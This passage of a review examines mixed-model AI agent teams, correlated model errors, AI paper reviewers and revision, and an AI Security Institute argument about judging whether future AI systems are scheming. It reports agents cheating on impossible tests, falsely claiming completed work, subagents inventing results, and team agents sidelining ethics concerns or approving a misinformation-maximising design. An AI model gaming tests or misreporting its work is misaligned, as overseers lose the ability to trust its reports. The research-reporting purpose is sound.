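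Which model planned and which verified made a larger difference. The score was 8.5 points higher when GPT-5.4 checked GLM-5.1's plans than when GLM-5.1 checked GPT-5.4's. Without a verifier, GPT-5.4's plans led to 80.4% accuracy and GLM-5.1's to 69.9%, so review by GLM-5.1, the weaker planner, made GPT-5.4's results worse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it could have written a better plan itself.

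They also report that adding a verifier to a two-agent team raised its accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, from 53.3% to 62.7%. They describe this 9.4-point gain as an improvement over the strongest two-agent team, but their tables include one that scored 60.0%, so the lead over the strongest is 2.7 points.

Mixing models can also sharply reduce accuracy. On SWEBench, a test of repairing software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.4% and GLM-5.1 scored 68.0% when each did both the planning and the execution. When Claude planned and GLM-5.1 executed, accuracy fell to 32.0%.

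The experiment is therefore good evidence that it matters which model fills which role. Jiang and colleagues did not measure error correlations, and lower correlation could explain little of their results.

### Equal budgets in EULER

*EULER* (Ren, 2026) describes a mathematical research system that runs on versions of Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Different models generate ideas, criticise them and verify the results, so one provider's model reviews what another's has drafted. EULER tries to settle a conjecture by translating it into a form that better tools can handle, then translating the answer back. For one conjecture about sums in finite groups, it turned the search for a counterexample into a calculation that a program could do exhaustively. The first translation failed a check because it treated repeated elements as one. Using the corrected translation, EULER found a sequence of 12 elements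 that refutes the conjecture.

Ren tested the system on 120 recent conjectures, mostly in combinatorics. Two reviewers judged whether each result settled the conjecture, without knowing which version of the system had produced it. To study the effect of mixing, Ren put the same caps on tokens, tool use, candidate solutions and cost in every condition. The last column below shows wrong conclusions as a share of all conclusions.

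| Condition | Conjectures resolved | Wrong conclusions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, model A | 10.2 | 4.2 | 29% |
| One agent, model B | 9.8 | 3.8 | 28% |
| One agent, model C | 8.9 | 4.6 | 34% |
| Same-model team | 11.1 | 3.7 | 25% |
| Mixed team | 12.8 | 3.0 | 19% |

The three single agents resolved an average of 9.6 conjectures. The same-model team, which gave one model several roles with separate contexts, resolved 11.1, and the mixed team resolved 12.8. Computation cost between $477 and $486 per conjecture in all five conditions, so extra computation does not explain the differences. Elsewhere, Ren gives a median of $238 for the full system. For a literature team, the lower share of wrong conclusions may matter more than the higher number of right ones.

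The comparison does not show whether the mixed team did better because its models' errors were less correlated or because a stronger model held a key role. Its verifier, for example, may have been the best of the three models at verifying, as happened on MCP-Atlas. To find out, Ren would have to run a same-model team for each of the three models and mixed teams with every assignment of models to roles.

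The gain from mixing is also only 1.7 conjectures out of 120. The standard deviation across runs of the full system was smaller, at 0.84, but a different set of conjectures could shift the results much more. In another of Ren's comparisons, the full system resolved 13 conjectures and a simpler version resolved 8, and even that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125).

Ren points out that 10 of the 13 resolutions in the main run involved a handoff between models. But such handoffs are bound to be common when different models fill the roles. It would be more useful to know how many of one model's errors were caught by a different model but would have been missed by a second copy of the same model.

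### When agents read each other's answers

In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) studied what happens to the differences between models once the models start to communicate. They used 11 optimisation problems, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 50 cities. A program scored each solution from 0 (a trivial answer) to 1 (the best known result). The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old. Every condition had the same limit of 200,000 tokens and ten minutes.

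They compared same-model and mixed teams directly on three of the problems. Mixing raised the score by 0.188 on average, but almost all of this came from the Erdős problem about how little a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. Without that problem, the gain was 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.109 to 0.139. GPT-4o answered the Erdős problem with the same kind of constant function every time, which scored 0.710. When a program picked the best proposal, the mixed teams averaged 0.568 and the same-model teams in the comparison averaged 0.031. The mixed teams evidently did well because they included GPT-4o, which scored higher by itself.

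A mixed team can still make sense when nobody knows in advance which model suits a task. Each of the three models was best on two of the six problems where their scores clearly differed. A user could run all three and use the program to pick the best answer, but a literature review has no such program.

Ann and colleagues then measured the effect of interaction by comparing each team with the same agents working independently. The figures are averages over eight problems.

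| How the agents worked | Same model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One agent solves, one reviews, one revises | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Independent proposals, then a synthesis | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Their explanation is that different models begin with different solutions but converge on similar ones as soon as they read each other's work in full. On one problem, where lower scores are better, a mixed debate improved from 889 to 72 after the agents exchanged criticisms, then worsened to 274 after they read each other's complete solutions. The same-model debate kept improving, from 436 to 132 to 66.

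This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Independent attempts by a mixed team set a higher baseline than independent attempts by one model, so interaction can lower the result by more. In the row with a reviewer, nearly the whole contrast comes from the Erdős problem, and without that problem both figures are about zero. The contrast in the debate row does not depend on it.

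Criticism from other models helped when the fault was easy to find. In one problem, the agents had to choose the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Mixed debates produced a valid answer in 10 of 10 runs and same-model debates in 2. In another, the agents had to find a large set of numbers with no three evenly spaced. Mixed debates never produced a valid answer, while same-model debates did in 6 of 10 runs. Adding up the weights shows whether a selection is too heavy, but finding an evenly spaced triple can mean checking thousands of combinations. In a literature review, a quotation that does not appear in its source is similarly easy to detect, but a missing line of research is harder to find, like the triple.

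Ann and colleagues also report that error correlations between providers vary by task, from −0.45 between Claude and GPT-4o on designing a drug-like molecule to +0.50 between Claude and Gemini on a route through 100 cities. These correlations come from a handful of runs, paired across models by seed number. Two runs with the same seed number probably have little in common beyond the task, so the correlations are poor estimates of *r*. Another calculation in the same paper is better evidence that the task matters. On circle packing, scores varied 15 times as much between models as between runs of one model. On the 100-city route, they varied only half as much between models as between runs, so a second provider's model would add about as little as another run of the first.

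### How often models make the same mistake

Larger studies have measured correlated errors directly, using questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the larger one, compared with 13% by chance.

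Changing the provider made little difference. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Accuracy mattered far more. The regression predicts about 14 points more agreement between two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A researcher who picks the best model from each of two companies therefore gets the kind of pair that shares the most mistakes. A different company name also does not guarantee a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

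Kim, Garg and colleagues also show how this affects a model that judges others. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own provider. It underrates more accurate models because it marks down their correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found, with a different measure of similarity, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

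Studies from 2026 show much the same pattern in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how models' errors correlate on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. The mean correlation between leading models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a model with publicly available weights.

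If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.42, 11% of errors get past both. Replacing one of them with an open model whose misses have a correlation of only 0.07 with the other's would reduce this to 5%, if the open model also missed 20%. If it missed 40%, 9% would get past both, and most of the benefit would be lost. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a similar trade-off, in which the judges with the most independent evidence do not always give the most accurate majority vote.

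Pairwise correlations also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all gave wrong answers to 3.3% of the questions in one set and 3.0% in a harder set. A standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 0.11% and 0.50%. The gap remained with only one model per provider. These percentages represent just 22 questions across the two sets, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them. Still, there are apparently a few questions that every model gets wrong, and adding another provider does not help with them.

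Correlations can be higher on open questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, judging and forecasting, so 0.42 can't be taken as the correlation between two models that check citations. The results still make it unsafe to assume that checkers from different providers are nearly independent.

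### What agreement between agents is worth

Suppose that 80% of the claims in a draft are true, and that a checker approves 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Among the claims it approves, 5% are false. If a second, equally good checker makes its errors independently of the first, 1.1% of the claims that both approve are false. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share is 3.1%, so about half of the improvement from adding the second checker is lost.

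Adding more checkers helps even less. *Hidden Clones* uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*Hidden Clones* (2026) applies this formula to models that answer questions about images. The formula also appears to underlie a result in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates were worth 1.65 independent ones. Errors in repeated estimates from one model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 estimates were worth 1.1. Mixing models was better than asking one model again, but by the same formula, no number of such models could be worth more than 1/0.591, or about 1.7, independent estimates.

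A vote can also discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

Agents can agree on a false claim because they learned it from the same text. Companies do not publish full lists of their training data, but their models were probably trained on many of the same web pages, papers and forum posts. If a popular summary of an alignment paper leaves out a qualification, models from three providers may all have learned the paper's claim without it.

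Agents that search during the task can also pick up the same error from their sources, such as the articles that wrongly called the Spanish plume moist. Even models with entirely different training will then agree on the error. Studies can share errors too, which affects conclusions drawn from many of them. Agreement is stronger evidence when the agents searched separately and their sources do not depend on one another.

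Disagreement between agents is more useful than agreement, because if two agents give incompatible accounts of a paper, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can check the paper. A team with mixed models could record each agent's verdict before the agents see each other's work, then send the conflicts to a reviewer. Recording the verdicts first also avoids the convergence that Ann and colleagues describe. The reviewer would still need to sample some of the claims on which the agents agree, because an error they share produces no conflict.

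### A test on literature

In each of the three experiments, researchers could score the answers with a benchmark, a program or a mathematician's check. A literature experiment has to use human judgement, which Ding and colleagues place in the lowest band when they rank ways to verify research. However, specialists could do much of the judging in advance.

The specialists could start with an accurate review of, say, the 70 papers on sycophancy that Ye and colleagues sorted, and plant errors in it. They might delete "often" from a claim about a trade-off, treat two papers as agreeing although they measure different behaviours, and leave out every paper on softened criticism. Models from several providers would then check the same draft separately. The specialists could record which errors each model missed and calculate *p*, *q* and *r* for each kind of error. The correlation may well be low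 for wrong numbers and high for missing papers, and a single average would hide this difference.

The test would need about 880 planted errors for each pair of checkers to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the joint miss rate from 12% to 8%. Fewer would be enough if every pair checked the same drafts. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so specialists should also mark some ordinary machine-written reviews without knowing which team wrote them.

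To test whole teams, the researchers would need every combination of writer and critic. Three models give nine pairs, including three unmixed pairs in which the same model does both jobs. Comparing the average of the mixed pairs with the average of the unmixed ones, as with the four MCP-Atlas teams, would largely cancel out differences in how well each model writes or criticises. All nine pairs and a single agent that writes and revises alone should have the same token limit.

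The researchers should also vary the search separately from the models. In half of the runs, the critic would receive the documents the writer used, and in the other half it would do its own search. A critic with the writer's documents can notice a misread paper but is unlikely to notice a missing one. If the writer's model doing a separate search found more omissions than another provider's model reading the writer's documents, a team would benefit more from a second search than from a second provider.

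## AI critics: the NeurIPS research questions, Agents4Science and agent organisations

Criticism improves a draft only if someone finds a fault, judges how much it matters and repairs it. An agent team may do one of these well and the others badly. A critic might list thirty faults without ranking them, or a writer might fix one paragraph and damage the next.

### Two research questions and their original authors

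*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) follows criticism from the first review to the finished paper. The study took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so an agent could not look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of API credit and wrote a paper. One of the original researchers then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

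In one question, about alignment, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked whether a language model's persona can be split into separate traits that developers control by changing the model's weights. The other question is how to build a detector that raises an alarm when TabPFN, a model for data in tables, loses accuracy because new data differ from the old.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the experts rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, David Africa gave the persona paper a 2 and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper a 1. The agents' literature reviews impressed both experts, but little of that reading appeared in the finished papers. The persona paper had 16 references, compared with 52 in the original, and the TabPFN paper had 36, compared with 69.

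Each agent had four critics. One was a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The other three were external AI tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink.

### Finding a fault

The agents' final self-reviews identified many of the same weaknesses as the experts.

| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The five main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
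| Persona | Measuring a trait by counting typical words may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| TabPFN | A few failed attempts cannot show that no method works | Failure with six hand-designed statistics does not rule out an advantage |
| TabPFN | The proposed test repeats earlier work | The method is off the shelf |

The match is closest on the TabPFN paper's overgeneralisation from a few failures. A critic of a literature review would need to catch this kind of error, because a conclusion can go too far even when every individual result is correct. On originality, Nguyen named the two earlier papers that the test resembled, which a writer can look up. The self-review's complaint, as Kirgis and colleagues quote it, is vaguer.

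Kirgis and colleagues took the experts' main criticisms and looked for matching ones in the self-reviews, so their comparison does not show how many of the self-reviews' other criticisms were mistaken.

A much larger set of AI reviews comes from Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 at which AI models were the main authors and reviewers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed 253 submissions (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). Newer models have superseded all three.

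Some of the reviews identified specific faults. One pointed out that a paper gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. All three models flagged another paper for contradicting itself about which biomarker best predicted patients' outcomes. An AI reviewer and a human reviewer separately objected that a transport study covered only two overlapping lines at off-peak times. The organisers chose these examples, so they show what the models could find but not how often the models missed something. A critic can find these faults by reading the paper alone, but would need the sources to find many of the faults in a literature review.

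The organisers used a separate program to check references. It extracted each title, searched the web for it and flagged the reference if it found no match. It flagged nothing in 111 submissions (44%) and at least one reference in each of the other 142. Some flagged works may well exist under slightly different titles, but the flags still helped readers see which references to check. The organisers posted them publicly next to the submissions.

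### Judging how much it matters

In their self-reviews, the agents never recommended accepting either paper. They mostly gave "weak reject", while the experts gave "reject" and "strong reject". More importantly, the agents listed the most damaging faults, such as the hand-picked traits and artificial data, but gave them about the same weight as the many minor ones.

The self-review of the persona paper also differed from the expert's assessment of what was interesting. Africa listed as a strength the finding that a model can adopt a misaligned model's style without its behaviour, because earlier work had led him to expect otherwise. The self-review apparently dismissed the same finding as nearly true by definition. A critic has to know what people in the field expected to see why the result was surprising.

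Kirgis and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad papers or would have rejected any paper. Both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected 90% of papers at random would reject both 81% of the time. A simple first test would be to give the same reviewers the two original papers mixed with the agents' versions. The experts' verdicts also have a weakness, because the experts had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Africa remarked in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's.

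The external tools disagreed. The Stanford reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were far less favourable, and one criticised the results for depending on single cases. Both agents gave too much weight to the favourable reviews and cited them in their final reports. A team with several critics therefore needs a rule for handling disagreement, or the writer may rely on the most favourable review.

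At Agents4Science, the three models also differed in how harshly they scored papers, on a scale from 1 to 6. One human expert, who had not seen the AI reviews, scored each of the 79 papers with the highest average AI scores.

| Reviewer | Average score, all submissions | Mean absolute difference from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
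| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The last column gives the average absolute difference between the model's score and the human's. A difference of about one point is weak evidence of good judgement. If human scores were spread evenly over 2, 3, 4 and 5, a program that gave every paper 3.5 would be off by 1.0 on average, about as close as Claude was. Bianchi and colleagues also don't report how far apart two human experts' scores would have been, so it is hard to know what a good result would look like.

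Gemini's reviews were sometimes far too generous. One called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left some experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable results. The organisers had adjusted the AI reviewers' shared instructions until their scores agreed better with human scores on past conference papers, but Gemini was still too lenient.

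Gemini's leniency also affected which papers human experts read. A submission went to an expert if its average AI score was at least 4.0, so a 6 from Gemini was enough to send on a paper that the other two models had each scored 3. The 79 papers that experts reviewed therefore probably include an unusually high share that Gemini overrated, and its average error on all submissions may be smaller than 2.73. No human reviewed the other 174 papers, so nobody knows how many good ones were rejected.

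Averaging critics does not remove this problem, because one lenient critic raises every average. A team could instead test each critic on a few drafts of known quality to see whether its verdicts separate the good drafts from the bad. This would also reveal a critic that rejects everything.

### Repairing the draft

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues acted on criticism, sometimes well. After the persona paper scored 3 out of 10 in a self-review, the agent ran the stronger experiments requested in the review. One experiment compared the paper's method with a rival on an equal training budget and overturned the paper's main claim, which the agent then withdrew. The agents also reported their failures openly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

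But the agents did not fix the faults that led the experts to reject the papers. When a review challenged the basis of a study, they narrowed the claim and added caveats. The TabPFN agent had tried and discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a weak reject, but never tried a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent, so lack of money was not the reason.

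The added caveats probably created a new problem by making the work hard to follow. Africa complained that the persona paper was so heavily hedged that he could hardly tell what the agent had done. In its own final review, the agent objected to a 40-line passage in which it argued with imaginary reviewers.

A literature team could respond to criticism in the same way. Suppose a critic points out that a review of sycophancy ignores models that soften their criticism of a user's work. The writer can add a sentence admitting the gap, or the team can search for the handful of papers on the subject and reconsider its conclusion. Both responses are honest, but only the second improves the review. A critic that checks whether the draft mentions the problem would accept either.

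Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. This agent used a dataset with a real shift, which the first agent had mostly avoided, but it also failed to produce an original result. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. The failures therefore don't seem specific to one model, although two questions and a single rerun are limited evidence for a general claim about agents.

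*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides larger numbers on a task much closer to a literature review. Five research agents wrote cited reports and then revised them. Experts had listed the points that a good answer to each question should cover. The researchers randomly chose a point missing from the report, and a language model asked for it in the words a user might choose. The agent did not have to find the fault or judge its importance, so the test measures only its ability to repair the report.

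The agents added the missing point more than 90% of the time. But they also damaged other parts of the report, which the researchers measured as

break rate = points whose score fell / points the earlier draft had covered at least partly.

The average break rate was 31%, so an agent whose report covered 20 points would typically add the one it was asked for and drop or weaken six others. Requests for formatting changes only had a break rate of 21%. Some of the measured breakage may be noise, since a language model scored the reports and might score the same text differently twice. Noise is unlikely to explain most of it, because one agent's break rate was only 8.5% when it was asked only to reflect on its report and revise it.

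Citations also got worse after revision. When OpenAI's agent was asked to add one point to a report, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. When Perplexity's agent was asked only to reflect and revise, it returned a report without any citations 68% of the time. Checking the citations in a first draft therefore doesn't guarantee that the revised draft is properly cited.

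Chen, Li and colleagues then tried two remedies on a smaller set of 75 questions. One turned the request into a step-by-step editing plan. The other gave the revision to a separate agent with a search tool. These are the results for OpenAI's agent when asked to add one point:

| How the report was revised | Break rate | Change in coverage (points) | Change in supported citations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
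| Original agent | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| Original agent with an editing plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| Separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |

The separate reviser produced the most complete reports but the worst citations. The editing plan worked better for another agent, DR Tulu, whose coverage and citations both improved slightly. All five agents broke less in their reports when they received several requests at once, so a critic should probably send all its objections together. The agents used older and mostly small models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and current models may revise more carefully.

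### When checking is everyone's job

A critic that receives a finished report can see all of it, whereas most agents in a team see only their own part of the work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects ethical constraints. The study gave teams of AI business consultants or software developers 12 tasks in which a commercial goal conflicted with an ethical one, and compared each team with a single agent running on the same model.

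With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Shen and colleagues' blog post about the study describes one case in which a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

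Some agents in the consultancy teams found the fault. They emailed their concerns to colleagues with narrower jobs, such as financial projections, who ignored the emails and later left the concerned agents out of the conversation. In one software run, an agent wrote a strategy for a news recommender that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. More generally, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

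The effect depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not shrink on the news recommender. The GPT models showed little or no penalty on most tasks.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and a remedy. One of their tasks was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at $1,000 per patient or less. It could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients would therefore cost an average of at least

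(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

Each team had eight coders and a project manager who divided the work. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. On a news recommender, the same model's team was only 3 points behind the single agent on safety. A good result on one task therefore did not predict the result on another, and the gap between teams and single agents showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

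Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review each other's work did not reliably bring the teams back to the level of a single agent. They tried assigning a reviewer to each coder, having coders review one another and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

Two other changes raised safety scores more. One was to make a coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the complete system and allowed to change any file. The other was a safety document, a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work and gave to every coder. The table shows average gains in safety score over an ordinary team, across five Claude models.

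| Arrangement | Sepsis (points) | News recommender (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Only the combination was reliable on both software tasks, and it still did worse than a single agent on the recommender. The lead alone worked well for sepsis but hardly at all for the recommender. On the consultancy tasks, only some models showed a clear gap. There, an independent ethics lead was enough for Opus 4.1's teams to outperform the single agent.

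Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. A language model read the agents' logs and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did each of these less often than a single agent. When the researchers controlled for the three behaviours, the single agent's lead on the sepsis task fell by 84%, from 24.1 points to 3.9.

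Among runs that were otherwise alike in these behaviours, those in which an agent tried to fix a problem scored 36 points higher. Those in which an agent discovered a problem scored 18 points lower, presumably because something had already gone wrong in them.

The statistical evidence has limits. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but not the behaviours, so something else could have caused both the testing and the better scores. The model that read the logs knew each run's final result, which may have influenced its judgements even though it was told to quote evidence. On the recommender, the three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

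### What this suggests for a literature team

Neither study of team responsibility involved reading papers, so applying their findings to a literature review is an inference. But the structure is similar, because each agent can do its part correctly while none checks whether the sections use "sycophancy" in the same sense or whether the conclusion follows from them. For example, PARIS's reviewer agent recommended accepting a manuscript even though the system's files gave different counts of the papers included in the review.

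Adding a reviewer may therefore achieve little if its job is to approve sections. LiRA was never tested without its reviewer, so it is unclear whether the reviewer helped. A critic from another provider might share fewer errors with the writer, but it would not make anyone responsible for the whole report.

A literature team could copy the safety lead by giving one agent responsibility for the final conclusion, access to the sources, and permission to change any section or order a new search. Kirgis and colleagues provide some evidence that this could help. In their logs, subagents invented or misrepresented results in five cases, and the orchestrator, which had explicit instructions to double-check such work, caught all five. But the same kind of orchestrator failed to rethink a weak study after repeated rejections, so giving an agent responsibility is not enough to give it good research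 judgement.

In a literature review, the counterpart of the safety document would be a page written before the search begins. It could define the main terms, state which kinds of sources count and describe what evidence would change the conclusion. Such a page might not make the team more thorough, since the safety document in the sepsis study did not lead agents to test more or find more problems. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents' decisions more conservative, which saves patients when the error to avoid is sending a sick person home. In a literature review, a general instruction to be careful could just produce more hedging. A specific instruction, such as "search the forums again if fewer than five posts are included", would require an action that a reader could check.

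## From many alignment studies to one conclusion: the UK AI Security Institute's argument

A literature review can describe ten papers accurately and still reach an overconfident conclusion if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute analysed this problem in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They write about safety assessments of future AI systems, which, like literature reviews, draw one conclusion from many studies.

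### From research results to a safety assessment

The paper examines a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under the plan, AI agents help researchers work out how to align the next generation of agents, which then helps align the one after it. People hand over more of the work each time. At each step, the programme has to produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Developers would release the agent if the estimated risk were low enough.

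Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activations. Somebody then has to judge how much these results reveal about the AI's behaviour after release.

Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, though people may still be good at judging the result. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't explain how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Physicists in the 19th century, for instance, widely accepted without good evidence that light travels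 through a medium called the aether, so asking more of them would not have exposed the error.

If people's judgement of a task is flawed, agents that learn from human feedback will learn those flaws, and human reviewers will tend to miss the resulting errors. These errors can occur at two levels. In an output-level failure, a single piece of research is wrong, as when a paper concludes that a model is honest from a test that measured something else. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece of research is correct and states its uncertainty accurately, but whoever combines the results misjudges how their uncertainties are related.

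In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work on special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. Charlie Griffin, a colleague at the institute, describes a trade-off between safe and direct feedback in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Testing a drug on a patient shows directly whether it works but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient. Capabilities researchers can usually find feedback that is both reasonably safe and direct, such as benchmark scores, but alignment researchers may have none. Bowkis and colleagues conclude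 that agents would have to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time.

The paper argues from examples and does not measure an error rate. It cites developers' figures for two models on coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time when the task was impossible, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but somebody caught the errors. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their claim that serious errors will go undetected is a prediction, and their main example of an aggregation failure is hypothetical.

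### Ten findings or one

In that example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how to understand an AI's behaviour, and if that theory is wrong, none of them is strong evidence.

The same thing can happen in a literature review. The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose that a review asks whether a training method makes models more honest, and that a reader starts with odds of 1 to 10 that it does, or a probability of about 9%. Ten papers report an improvement, and each one doubles the odds. If the findings are independent, the odds become

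(1/10) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 102 to 1,

which is a confidence of about 99%. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and count as a single finding, the odds become

(1/10) × 2 = 1 to 5,

which is a confidence of about 17%. The papers, the citations and the sentences describing each result could be identical in both cases, so a citation check would not distinguish between them.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the ten papers tested different models but all used the same honesty benchmark. Each paper adds evidence that the method raises scores on that benchmark, but not that the benchmark measures honesty. The benchmark might, for example, give higher scores to models that know more facts, even if they don't report their beliefs more truthfully.

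Let *v* be the probability that the benchmark is valid. If it is valid, each finding doubles the odds. If it is not, assume that the method would raise scores just as reliably without making models honest. Then *n* findings multiply the odds by

1 / (*v*/2ⁿ + 1 − *v*).

| Probability that the benchmark is valid | Confidence after ten papers | Highest possible confidence with more papers |
|---|---|---|
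| 100% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 91% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% | 17% |

A 10% chance that the benchmark is invalid lowers confidence from 99% to 50%, and more papers that use the same benchmark hardly help. A second benchmark would help much more. If five of the ten papers used one that was also 90% likely to be valid, and its weaknesses were unrelated to those of the first, confidence would be about 86%. Counting ten papers as one finding makes sense when the benchmark is as likely to be invalid as valid, as the bottom row shows.

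This problem is harder to see in a written review, because a review seldom states a probability. A writer agent that reports "consistent evidence across ten studies" has in effect treated the findings as independent, and a reader can't tell whether it considered that they might not be.

Shared benchmarks are easy to notice, but other links between papers can be harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process, including its common methods and concepts. They point out that papers can be dependent as a group even if no two of them are correlated. For example, if someone tosses two coins and places a third heads up when the first two match and tails up when they don't, any two of the three coins look independent, but those two always determine the third. An agent that compared papers only in pairs could miss such a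 connection.

The connections can also change suddenly. If a future model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

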